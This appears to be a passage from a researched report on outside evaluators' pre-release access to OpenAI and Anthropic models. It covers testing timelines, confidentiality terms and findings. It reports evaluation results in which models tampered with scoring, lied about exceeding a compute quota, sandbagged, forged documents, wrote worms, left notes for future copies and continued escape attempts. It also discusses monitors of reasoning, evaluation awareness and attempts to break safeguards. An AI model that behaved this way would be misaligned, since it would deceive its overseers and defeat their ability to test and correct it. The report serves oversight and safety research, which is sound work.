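The institutes wrote that nobody should read their results as an indication of whether a model was safe or suitable for release, and they called the findings preliminary and partial. They had spent much less on each task than a human expert would have cost. An attacker with more money could run the model for longer, and users would have months to discover techniques that the testers had missed. The scores are therefore better read as a minimum estimate of what the models could do. The comparisons for Sonnet have a further bias because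 the testers tuned their agents mainly for the two Sonnet models, to avoid underestimating how far the new one had advanced.

The tests also appear to have used fairly shallow access to the models. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* lists four techniques: question answering, agent tasks, probing by experts and attempts to break the safeguards. A tester can do all of these with ordinary queries. The o1 report does not describe any fine-tuning or inspection of the model's internals. The institutes may have had deeper access than they used or disclosed, but the published results do not depend on it.

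The main US tests in cyber, biology and machine learning all used public benchmarks, which the developers could have run without a government. The British institute contributed more new material through its private puzzles and unpublished biology tests, but just over half of its software and reasoning tasks came from METR.

The two exercises consisted mostly of automated tests with some expert probing, and the institutes reported no trials of whether people did better with a model's help. On AISI's timetable, two to four weeks would have been enough for this work, which gives only a rough estimate of how long the testers had.

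### The US institute's new mission in June 2025

NIST had presented the agreements as building on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. On 3 June the new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, dropped "Safety" from the institute's name, renaming it CAISI, and gave it a different mission. He criticised earlier policy for using national security as a pretext for regulation and wanted the centre to support American innovation and oppose foreign rules that he considered burdensome.

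The centre's testing role changed less than its new name suggests. Lutnick kept it as the industry's main contact in government for testing, and it could still make voluntary agreements with developers. He told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons, and to examine foreign AI systems. Cyberattacks and biology were already among the main subjects of the 2024 tests, so the centre could continue that work.

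The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have survived, since the centre renegotiated them in 2026. But they were voluntary and their terms were private, so the government and the companies could have changed how the agreements worked in the meantime without telling anyone. The centre's new name alone is therefore poor evidence that the US government gained or lost access to unreleased models in 2025.

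## OpenAI's access for government institutes, METR and Apollo

METR tested OpenAI's reasoning models before the joint government test of o1. It received o1-mini on 28 August 2024 and o1-preview on 3 September, and measured how well the models could work without supervision and carry out AI research. It finished on 9 September, three days before OpenAI released both models, so it had 12 days with o1-mini and six with o1-preview. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen, quotes these dates from METR's report. The post is a useful collection of testing times, but an AI model did most of the research and miclchen only spot-checked it.

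METR and Apollo had also tested the full o1. METR published its own account of the model on 31 January 2025, eight weeks after the release, according to the list in *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. METR received an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 one week before the model's release on 27 February 2025. OpenAI (2025) described GPT-4.5 as its largest model yet and wrote that its safety tests had found no significant increase in risk over existing models.

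### The report that testing had shrunk from months to days

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing. It cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). They said OpenAI's staff and outside groups had recently had only days to assess new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. They blamed competition from Meta, Google and xAI. One current tester called the change "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

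The sources also complained about the quality of the tests. OpenAI had promised to check whether fine-tuning could make its models useful for dangerous purposes such as making biological weapons, but had done so only with older, less capable models. Testers often worked on checkpoints, which are unfinished versions of a model. A former technical employee called this bad practice because OpenAI kept developing the models after the tests.

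OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automated tests had made its work more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI does not seem to have denied that testing had become shorter. It pointed out that no common standard required fine-tuning, and said it followed best practice and documented its methods openly. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarises the complaints and the reply.

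METR's dates allow a partial check of the report.

| Model | METR's first access | Public release | Time METR spent testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 28 August 2024 | 12 September 2024 | 12 days |
| o1-preview | 3 September 2024 | 12 September 2024 | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | about 20 February 2025 | 27 February 2025 | up to 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | — | 16 April 2025 | 15 days or three weeks |
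| GPT-5 | 10 July 2025 | 7 August 2025 | three weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 4 November 2025 | 19 November 2025 | about two weeks |

METR already had days rather than months for testing in September 2024, seven months before the Financial Times story, and it later got more time, so "from months to days" does not describe its experience. The six months for GPT-4 probably covered all of OpenAI's internal and external testing, and OpenAI never published how much of that time METR's predecessor had. Comparing that whole period with one tester's share of a later one exaggerates the change.

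The report may still be right about other testers. Some of the outside experts who tested GPT-4o had access to versions of it starting in early March 2024, more than two months before its launch in May. METR's dates also don't cover how long OpenAI's own staff had to test, which was half of the complaint.

OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini five days after the Financial Times story. OpenAI said METR's work lasted 15 days, while METR said it had "only three weeks", which may include time for analysis after its access ended. Both figures are longer than the "days" the Financial Times reported, but METR did not consider the time enough. In comments quoted in TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR wrote that it had tested o3 in "a relatively short time", with only simple software for running the model as an agent, and that more effort would probably have produced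 higher scores.

In July 2025, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI set a benchmark of at least 20 working days for most evaluations of the most serious risks. GPT-5 is the only model in the table that meets it. METR had the model for exactly 20 working days before its release, but sent OpenAI its preliminary results on the 17th of those days, which left OpenAI less than a week to act on them.

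### What the testers of o3 could not see

OpenAI gave early access to o3 and o4-mini to METR, Apollo, the American and British government institutes, and Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular. The American institute tested the models' abilities in cyberattacks and biology. The British institute tested their abilities in cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, and autonomy, and also received an early version of the safeguards. OpenAI offered its outside testers both early checkpoints and the final release candidates, but METR's results came from the early checkpoints. OpenAI's system card for the models summarizes the work of METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs, but lists only the subjects the two institutes tested.

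METR found that o3 cheated in about 1% of its attempts at tasks. In one exercise, the model had to make a program run faster, and in 5 of 24 attempts it tampered with the scoring to record an implausibly short time. A model that manipulates a test to raise its score might also manipulate one to lower it. Researchers call this sandbagging, and it would lead testers to underestimate the model's abilities. METR noticed no deliberate sandbagging in o3's outputs, but warned that it might not be visible there. Testers would probably need to see the model's reasoning to detect it reliably.

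Apollo faced the same limit. It gave the models a goal, strongly pushed them to pursue it, and checked whether they deceived anyone while doing so. In one test, a model had 100 units of computing credit and was told not to change the quota. It raised the quota to 500, and when an administrator asked, it claimed to have stayed within the limit. Both models scored lower for scheming than o1, and Apollo thought it unlikely that either would cause a catastrophe by scheming. It suggested that reading the models' reasoning traces would help assess the risk of smaller harms, such as a model misleading a user about faulty code.

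Pattern Labs checked whether o3 could break into test systems. The model solved 16 of 19 easy challenges, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. Pattern Labs concluded that o3 would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker.

### Reasoning traces and background information for METR

OpenAI let METR read GPT-5's reasoning. METR used another AI system to search it for signs of sandbagging, and the results helped persuade METR that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. The search also found many cases of cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

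Reasoning traces are useful evidence only if the developer has not trained the model to make them look harmless, and only the developer knows whether it has. METR therefore also sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of questions about how it had built and trained the model. OpenAI's answers made METR more confident in its results.

METR later published a summary of OpenAI's answers about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model from November 2025. OpenAI said it had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities or put direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. It also said it had shared any techniques known to drastically improve the model's performance, and knew of no evidence that contradicted METR's core results. METR did not verify these statements, so this part of the assessment depended on OpenAI's word. But a false answer would be more embarrassing for OpenAI than no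 answer, and the checklist records what the company claimed.

METR also published an unusually full log of its access to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max:

- On 4 November it received an early checkpoint, and the next day a version that displayed its reasoning. It also sent OpenAI the checklist on 5 November.
- On 7 November it received a newer checkpoint.
- On 10 November OpenAI answered the most important questions on the checklist.
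- On 11 November METR learned that the checkpoint of 7 November was the final one.
- On 12 November it learned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint, and that it should ideally run its tests again.
- On 14 November it sent OpenAI a preliminary report.

METR used results collected after the warning, except where it clearly referred to the early checkpoint, so it had two days to gather them for the preliminary report and a week before publication. The episode also weakens OpenAI's earlier defence of checkpoints. Even if a tester has the final version, a fault in the copy can spoil the results, and a tester with two weeks has little time to recover.

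METR also saw less of the reasoning than the phrase "access to reasoning traces" suggests. It checked 81 records from two checkpoints, mostly with an automated monitor, and found no indication of sandbagging. In an earlier trial, the monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging. The version with visible reasoning came without "zero data retention", a promise that the developer will not store what testers send and receive, so a tester's private tasks may remain on the developer's servers. This may be partly why METR did not read the reasoning for all its main tests, though it gave no explanation.

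METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a "time horizon" of 2 hours 42 minutes, meaning it succeeds half the time on tasks that take people that long. The estimate was 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 and about 1 hour 30 minutes for o3. Confidential information from OpenAI helped METR set an upper limit for the next six months. METR concluded that, unless progress broke from its trend, OpenAI's models were unlikely to speed up AI research tenfold or survive independently of humans in that period. ARC Evals could not have made such a forecast from GPT-4's answers alone.

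### The institutes' work on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5

The UK institute tested a different part of OpenAI's systems, the safeguards against biological misuse, in more depth. In May 2025 it began testing these safeguards for ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf, and GPT-5. OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, so the institute had about two months before the first launch and three before the second. Unlike earlier tests, this work extended across more than one model.

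These products have several layers of protection. The model may refuse a request, a separate monitor may flag the conversation, and OpenAI may ban the account. Ordinary users often can't tell which layer blocked their request. OpenAI let the British testers switch off some protections, including account bans, so that they could examine the others separately. It also let them read the monitors' reasoning, which showed why a monitor had flagged one exchange and missed another.

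UK AISI also received safeguards that OpenAI was still developing, versions of the models with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI's internal guidance on what counts as biological misuse. OpenAI built special test configurations in response to earlier findings. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) gives the main account of this work. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the institute had in-depth access, including non-public tools and details of the safeguards.

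The two teams met about once a week. The institute reported weaknesses, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and the institute tested them again. This work produced more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product's configuration, and to others by correcting how it enforced its policies or training its monitors further. It did not publish how long each fix took, but the work continued through both launches, so at least some of the changes could have been made before release.

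By the end, the institute considered the safeguards substantially stronger, according to OpenAI. Finding a method that worked against the whole system now took sophisticated techniques, and developing one set off many warnings. OpenAI would probably notice an ordinary attacker doing this and ban the account. The testers had advantages that real attackers lack, so their successes do not show how often outsiders would succeed. The result was still more useful than the 2024 finding that Claude's safeguards could be broken, because the institute kept testing long enough to see whether the repairs worked.

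The American institute, by then renamed CAISI, examined whether outsiders could take over ChatGPT Agent. Early access helped its team learn how the system was built, but the team attacked the version already on sale. It found two previously unknown weaknesses. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using in that session and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI's demonstration succeeded about half the time.

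OpenAI fixed the problem within one working day of receiving the report, the fastest repair in its account. Because users already had the product, the case supports giving testers continuing access more than it supports testing before release. It also shows the value of a tester with several kinds of expertise. CAISI first thought attackers couldn't exploit the weaknesses, but changed its mind after combining knowledge of ordinary software security with knowledge of AI agents.

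In *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, Hersey (2025) described OpenAI's and Anthropic's closer relations with the institutes as part of an effort to avoid strict rules.

### The terms OpenAI sets for outside evaluators

By default, OpenAI gives outside evaluators models in the form it intends to release. It grants deeper access, such as non-public information or versions with reduced safeguards, when it agrees that a test needs it. For GPT-5, several evaluators could read the model's reasoning, and those testing cyberattacks and biology had versions with and without safeguards. OpenAI also asked biology experts to work through their own scenarios with a reduced-safeguard version and judge how much it would help a novice.

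OpenAI used outsiders differently for gpt-oss, its open-weight models. The main danger was that somebody would download them and fine-tune them for harmful purposes. By 2025 OpenAI was again fine-tuning a new model this way itself to look for dangerous abilities, but outside reviewers could only check its work, using the methods and results it gave them over several weeks. OpenAI argued that few outsiders had the equipment to repeat the experiment. It changed the fine-tuning in response to the reviewers' comments and published its reasons for rejecting the remaining recommendations.

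Evaluators sign confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI reviews what they want to publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) contains excerpts from these contracts. One excerpt makes anything an evaluator learns from an unreleased model confidential unless OpenAI approves its publication in writing. Another makes the agreement's own terms confidential. A third gives researchers more freedom to publish noncommercial work if it relies on the public version of the model.

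METR confirmed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. They had an informal understanding that this review was about confidential information, and the review did not change METR's conclusions. But OpenAI could legally block any conclusion that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". Sato, a METR staff member, wrote that METR had removed details of the assurance checklist, some longer passages of reasoning and some context about its preliminary results from its GPT-5 report, but that these cuts did not affect the conclusions.

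This risk of censorship is greatest when a report is most critical. There is no public evidence that OpenAI has ever blocked a report, but the terms would make such evidence hard to obtain.

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside evaluators and says payment never depends on the result. METR declines payment for its evaluations but accepts free use of the models, which OpenAI counts as compensation.

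### From GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra

The record for 2026 has more gaps. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April, before OpenAI released the model later that month. The UK institute published a cyber evaluation of GPT-5.5. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the model passed 71.4% of the institute's expert-level tasks and became the second model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated break-in to a company network.

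METR lists an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, dated 26 June 2026, as a partnership with OpenAI. METR probably had access to the model before its public release, because it published its reports on most earlier OpenAI models on release day and one later account describes Sol as a July model. The list omits how long the test lasted and which checkpoint METR tested.

No GPT-6 model had an entry by late November. This does not prove that OpenAI refused METR access, because METR also contributes to system cards without publishing a separate report. OpenAI and METR were still working together in August, when METR investigated the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

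OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, first to selected organisations and then more widely over the following days, according to its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. The UK institute had tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). The institute tested in a simulated environment whether the model would attack targets outside its assignment. The model completed a software supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that others rely on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

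The institute published these results on 28 September, more than three weeks after the release began. The dates of its access are not public, so it is unclear whether OpenAI had time to respond to the findings before customers received the model.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, reports that Astra could discover and exploit previously unknown flaws in widely used software and mobile systems, including several that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed. Irregular is reporting the flaws to the people responsible for the software. OpenAI's own tests of cyber jailbreaks measured refusals rather than ability, and OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for Sol.

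On 1 December 2026 the UK institute published results from Zero Energy, the hardest cyber test it had built. The test simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. The institute spent five months on it with the security company SpecterOps and deliberately left no way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the institute had expected no model released in 2026 to succeed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

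The institute's technical report gives median solving times of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. The "just over five hours" in many press reports was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, at 5 hours and 18 minutes, so the median is the better measure of how long the model usually takes.

The conditions favoured the models because the institute had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and one important Windows protection did not work in the simulation. A configuration error also let the models reach internal systems from the start, though without passwords. The institute described this as a position of "assumed compromise", according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The institute still regarded the results as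 a minimum, because more computing time, better software or human help could have improved them.

The British institute probably tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the institute tested a pre-release version from 10 to 13 November and that OpenAI released the model in the middle of the month, but it does not name its source for the test dates. The dates are plausible, though given the solving times, the institute must have run several attempts at once to finish 12 in four days. If the dates are right, OpenAI gave Britain access to an unreleased model about two months after the White House request of September 2026 that put such access in doubt.

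UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50* reports that OpenAI said it released the public version two weeks before the results, with stricter limits and a separate check on users who wanted its cyber functions. That puts the release around 17 November, only a few days after the British tests ended.

The National Cyber Security Centre, which had reviewed the design of Zero Energy, published advice alongside the results, about two weeks after OpenAI's customers received the model. It told British organisations to treat any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date, and to repair exposed systems within hours instead of days. It expected open-weight models to reach a similar level during 2027.

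## Anthropic's access for government institutes, METR and Apollo

Anthropic publicly supported outside testing before it gave the British government early access to its models. The UK institute did not test Claude 3 before release. Its first pre-release test of a Claude model was of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in June 2024.

Early testing by the institute seems to have become routine after that. When Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute in September 2026, ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* called it the first time the company had left the institute out. That claim is too broad, given what happened with Claude 3, and the article also confuses Mythos 5 with an earlier model, Mythos Preview. The article is therefore weak evidence that the institute tested any particular model, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.7 or Opus 5,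 and it cannot cover Opus 5.5, which came out later that month.

The table lists releases for which more is known about individual testers.

| Release | Outside tester | What the tester examined |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Apollo | An early checkpoint, for sabotage and deception |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | US and UK institutes | The model before release, for weapons, cyber and autonomy risks |
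| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo | The model, without meaningful results |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | METR | Anthropic's written case about the model's risks, after release |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | UK institute | The model, for cyberattacks and sabotage, while only partners could use it |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | METR | Ability to do AI research |
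| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | METR | Ability to do AI research |

### Apollo's advice not to deploy an early Claude Opus 4

Anthropic published its first detailed alignment assessment with Claude Opus 4. The company looked for signs that the model might deceive people or pursue goals of its own. It also hired Apollo to test an early checkpoint for problems its own staff might have missed.

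As with OpenAI's o3, Apollo pushed the model towards a goal and watched for deception. It used system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. Most told the model to pursue some goal "at any cost", and none asked it to be an ordinary helpful and honest assistant.

The checkpoint resorted to deception more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied. In some cases it forged legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself, or tried to write worms (programs that copy themselves from one computer to another). When Apollo asked about its actions afterwards, it sometimes kept up the deception. It could also score badly on a test on purpose when it learned that a high score would lead to its withdrawal.

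The model schemed so often that Apollo advised against deploying it "either internally or externally". Apollo did not think it could cause a catastrophe this way, however. Its attempts would probably have failed in practice, and it was worse than two earlier Claude models at sabotaging other AI systems.

Anthropic published this advice in its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. It replied that its own staff had seen much the same behaviour, and attributed it mainly to the checkpoint obeying harmful system prompts far too readily, a fault it had not yet fixed when Apollo ran the tests. It also pointed out that the scenarios were artificial, with company names such as "SocialMedia Co.", but still called the increase over Claude 3.7 Sonnet "highly concerning".

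Anthropic believed that the final model behaved roughly like its other released models in such scenarios. But if a prompt led the model to believe that it had already escaped from Anthropic's servers, it would generally continue the escape. Anthropic linked this to the same excessive obedience. It added specific countermeasures, but so late in training that the behaviour was still largely present at release. Anthropic considered the danger small because the model rarely started escape attempts and the company's security would probably stop them.

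At launch, Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model and relied on its own audits of similar scenarios. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* found it strange that Anthropic had not hired Apollo again to test the final version. The contributor thought companies that neither admitted nor tried to reduce such risks were far worse.

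Apollo Research later compared the two versions, with Anthropic's permission, in *More Capable Models Are Better At In-Context Scheming* (2025), published on 19 June. It found that the released model schemed significantly less than the checkpoint. This supports Anthropic's claim that it had largely fixed the problem, and means Anthropic did not release the version Apollo had warned about. But the result came about a month after the launch, too late to affect it.

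The American and British institutes also tested Claude Opus 4 before its release. Anthropic wrote that they had independently assessed risks from weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and autonomous action, but the system card's short passage about them doesn't give their findings or the length of their testing window. Anthropic also gave no dates for Apollo's work. The institutes were due to receive a "minimally redacted" copy of the internal capabilities report Anthropic used to decide how strong the model's safeguards should be, so they could compare Anthropic's reasoning with their own results.

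### The institutes' work on safeguards

By September 2025, the institutes' work with Anthropic had expanded beyond single models. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, government testers received systems at several stages of development, configurations unavailable to ordinary customers, and internal security information. They also tried to get past early versions of the safeguards using data from the classifiers, which are separate programs that screen conversations for dangerous content.

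Anthropic said the findings led it to change its defences. UK AISI confirmed that it had in-depth access, as it did at OpenAI. Both companies let the institutes examine safeguards while there was still time to change them.

### METR's review of the sabotage risk report

In 2025, METR reviewed the argument in a report Anthropic had drafted on the "sabotage risk" of Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. This is the risk that a misaligned model would act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Both models were already public, so the review could not affect their release. Anthropic described the report as practice for possible future obligations under its own safety policy (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*).

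Anthropic based its case on the claims that Opus 4 was unreliable on long and complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. The company then considered nine ways sabotage could lead to disaster, such as a model inserting hidden flaws into code or corrupting the training data of its successors.

METR received a draft on 20 August 2025 and published its conclusions on 28 October, almost ten weeks later. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave it the following material:

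- the full report, along with the version prepared for the public
- a draft review by Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing team
- sample data from the alignment tests of Claude Opus 4
- the internal evidence that Opus 4 had not crossed the company's next threshold for autonomy

METR also had permission to ask Apollo about its test of the early checkpoint.

METR sent Anthropic an assurance checklist similar to the one it had used for GPT-5. In one item, METR asked whether training had put pressure on the model's reasoning. Anthropic first replied that the pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that its answer might be wrong, and revised parts of the report. The revision was probably the most useful result of the review, because it changed what Anthropic claimed.

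METR also tried to verify the other answers. It asked to interview employees who had not seen those answers, and Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers. METR interviewed only one person before publishing and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective computing power had gone into the newer models.

The redactions from the public report were fairly small. Anthropic removed technical details about filtering training data, training its models, the differences between model generations, and the state of its internal research. It said it did this to prevent misuse and protect commercially sensitive information. METR compared the redacted and unredacted versions and found the redactions reasonable. Anthropic had marked where each redaction was, so readers could be confident that it had not quietly changed the rest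 of the text.

METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. Its final review listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, down from six and 17 in an earlier version, partly because Anthropic had addressed some of the earlier issues. Its main remaining objection was that Opus 4 might act on bad motives while its written reasoning showed little sign of them. METR thought this unlikely, given the model's limited abilities.

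Anthropic reviewed the document before publication under a confidentiality agreement and made no changes. *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, praised the report more for the precedent it set than for its conclusion. It described the report as the first time a developer had made something like a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

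### METR's reviews of the reports on Claude Opus 4.6

METR repeated the exercise for Claude Opus 4.6, again after the model's release. It received the report on 11 February 2026, asked more than two dozen questions, and sent Anthropic a draft review two weeks later. Anthropic shared a revised report on 3 March, and METR (2026) published separate reviews of the two versions on 12 March.

This time METR saw five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR thought that publishing them would disadvantage Anthropic without helping the public understand the risk much better, though Anthropic could have released some of the information in one passage with little downside. None of the cut material had much influence on METR's conclusions.

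In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible", but found several parts of Anthropic's argument weak. Anthropic's main evidence about the limits of the model's abilities was a survey of 16 employees. In the final results, none believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better software around it. But five had originally said this was likely or already possible, and they changed their answers only after Anthropic followed up with them. METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them.

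While measuring how long a task Opus 4.6 could complete, METR also found 19 attempts in which the model cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5. The comparison is rough because METR did not use identical methods to detect cheating in the two models. Because of these examples, METR thought Anthropic's alignment tests might have missed other problems of similar severity. It was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from those tests.

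Anthropic published a high score for the model's ability to carry out suspicious tasks without attracting attention. It then told METR privately that the experiment had methodological problems and that the true score was probably lower. This made METR less worried about that result but more worried about the report in general, because other experiments might contain errors nobody had caught.

METR would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Evaluators who review such a report before release lack this evidence, so METR's agreement is not a good guide to what it would have concluded at that stage.

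Anthropic had the right to veto the whole review. METR accepted this because the process was still a pilot, but it wants future agreements to let the company remove only sensitive information. METR could tell the public throughout that it was doing the review, so people would at least have noticed if it never appeared. In the end, METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model.

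In May, METR (2026) was more critical of another part of Anthropic's case, the February argument that Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR found that another staff survey provided little evidence, partly because its sample was small, and that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because its own tests also pointed to a low risk, as did the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

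By then Opus 4.6 was no longer Anthropic's most capable model. The company had announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that the review did not cover that model.

### Apollo's inconclusive test of Opus 4.6

According to *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critical post on LessWrong, Apollo could not produce meaningful results for Opus 4.6 because the model too often recognised that it was being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. It limits what behavioural tests can show, because a model that behaves well when it recognises a test may behave differently in real use.

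The post criticised Anthropic for treating the episode as a minor procedural matter. This criticism seems fair, since Apollo's earlier work on Opus 4 had given the clearest outside warning about any Claude model. But Apollo could not tell whether Opus 4.6 was more dangerous than its predecessors, so the lack of results is not evidence that it was.

More time with the model would not necessarily solve the problem. Testers need scenarios the model cannot distinguish from ordinary work, or a way to measure how its behaviour changes when it suspects a test. METR also recommended that Anthropic investigate this. The problem remained in the company's next major model, Mythos Preview. It privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview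 Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*.

### The UK institute's test of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. The model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic therefore offered it only to selected organisations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work.

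Because there was no public release, any test in April counts as pre-deployment access under the usual definition. It is harder to tell whether the UK institute had the model before Anthropic's partners did. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the company gave the model to outside groups, including government organisations, and used their results in its risk assessment. Some outsiders must therefore have finished testing before the announcement. Anthropic's staff had used an early version since 24 February. If no outsider had the model before the staff did, outsiders had at most six weeks to test it before the announcement.

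The institute tested Mythos Preview on hacking puzzles and simulated attacks on whole networks. On expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025, it succeeded 73% of the time. The main network test was The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company that the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, and did so in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

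The model failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which was designed to test attacks on industrial systems. It got stuck in the ordinary computer network before reaching the industrial part, so the failure shows little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them. The simulations had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network. The model was still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process, so a higher limit would probably have produced better results.

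In May the institute tested a newer checkpoint, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The April results had therefore underestimated what the model could do a month later. They were still useful as a warning, because the institute could tell organisations to install security updates and restrict access to their systems while most attackers had no access to the model.

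The institute also tested whether Mythos Preview was inclined to commit sabotage. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, found the results troubling.

### The Fable and Mythos 5 models

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to approved users. It soon had to suspend both because of American export restrictions. Anthropic reported that METR's testing was consistent with its conclusion that the model was still well below Anthropic's human engineers at AI research and development. The UK institute also tested Mythos 5 and published findings about "unsanctioned agent behaviour", but this does not establish that the institute had access before release.

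METR tested the next pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which came out on 1 September, and its findings on their ability to do AI research again agreed with Anthropic's. But Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low. It attributed the change to recent disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity evaluations. METR's findings on research ability could not have revealed that problem.

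In the same month, Anthropic pledged to embed outside evaluators in the company, while the UK institute still had no early access to Mythos 5.1. The pledge does not require Anthropic to give Britain access, so its public support for outside testing is a weak guide to which testers it will admit. It has given access more consistently to METR than to the British government.

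## Google DeepMind's access, from Gemini Ultra to Gemini 4 Argon

According to press reports, Google DeepMind was the first developer to give the UK institute an unreleased model, Gemini Ultra, in the winter of 2023–24. Eighteen months later, 60 British lawmakers wrote a letter accusing the company of breaking its promise over a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. At the time, Google had not yet admitted that it had given the institute that model only after releasing it to the public.

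### The release of Gemini 2.5 Pro

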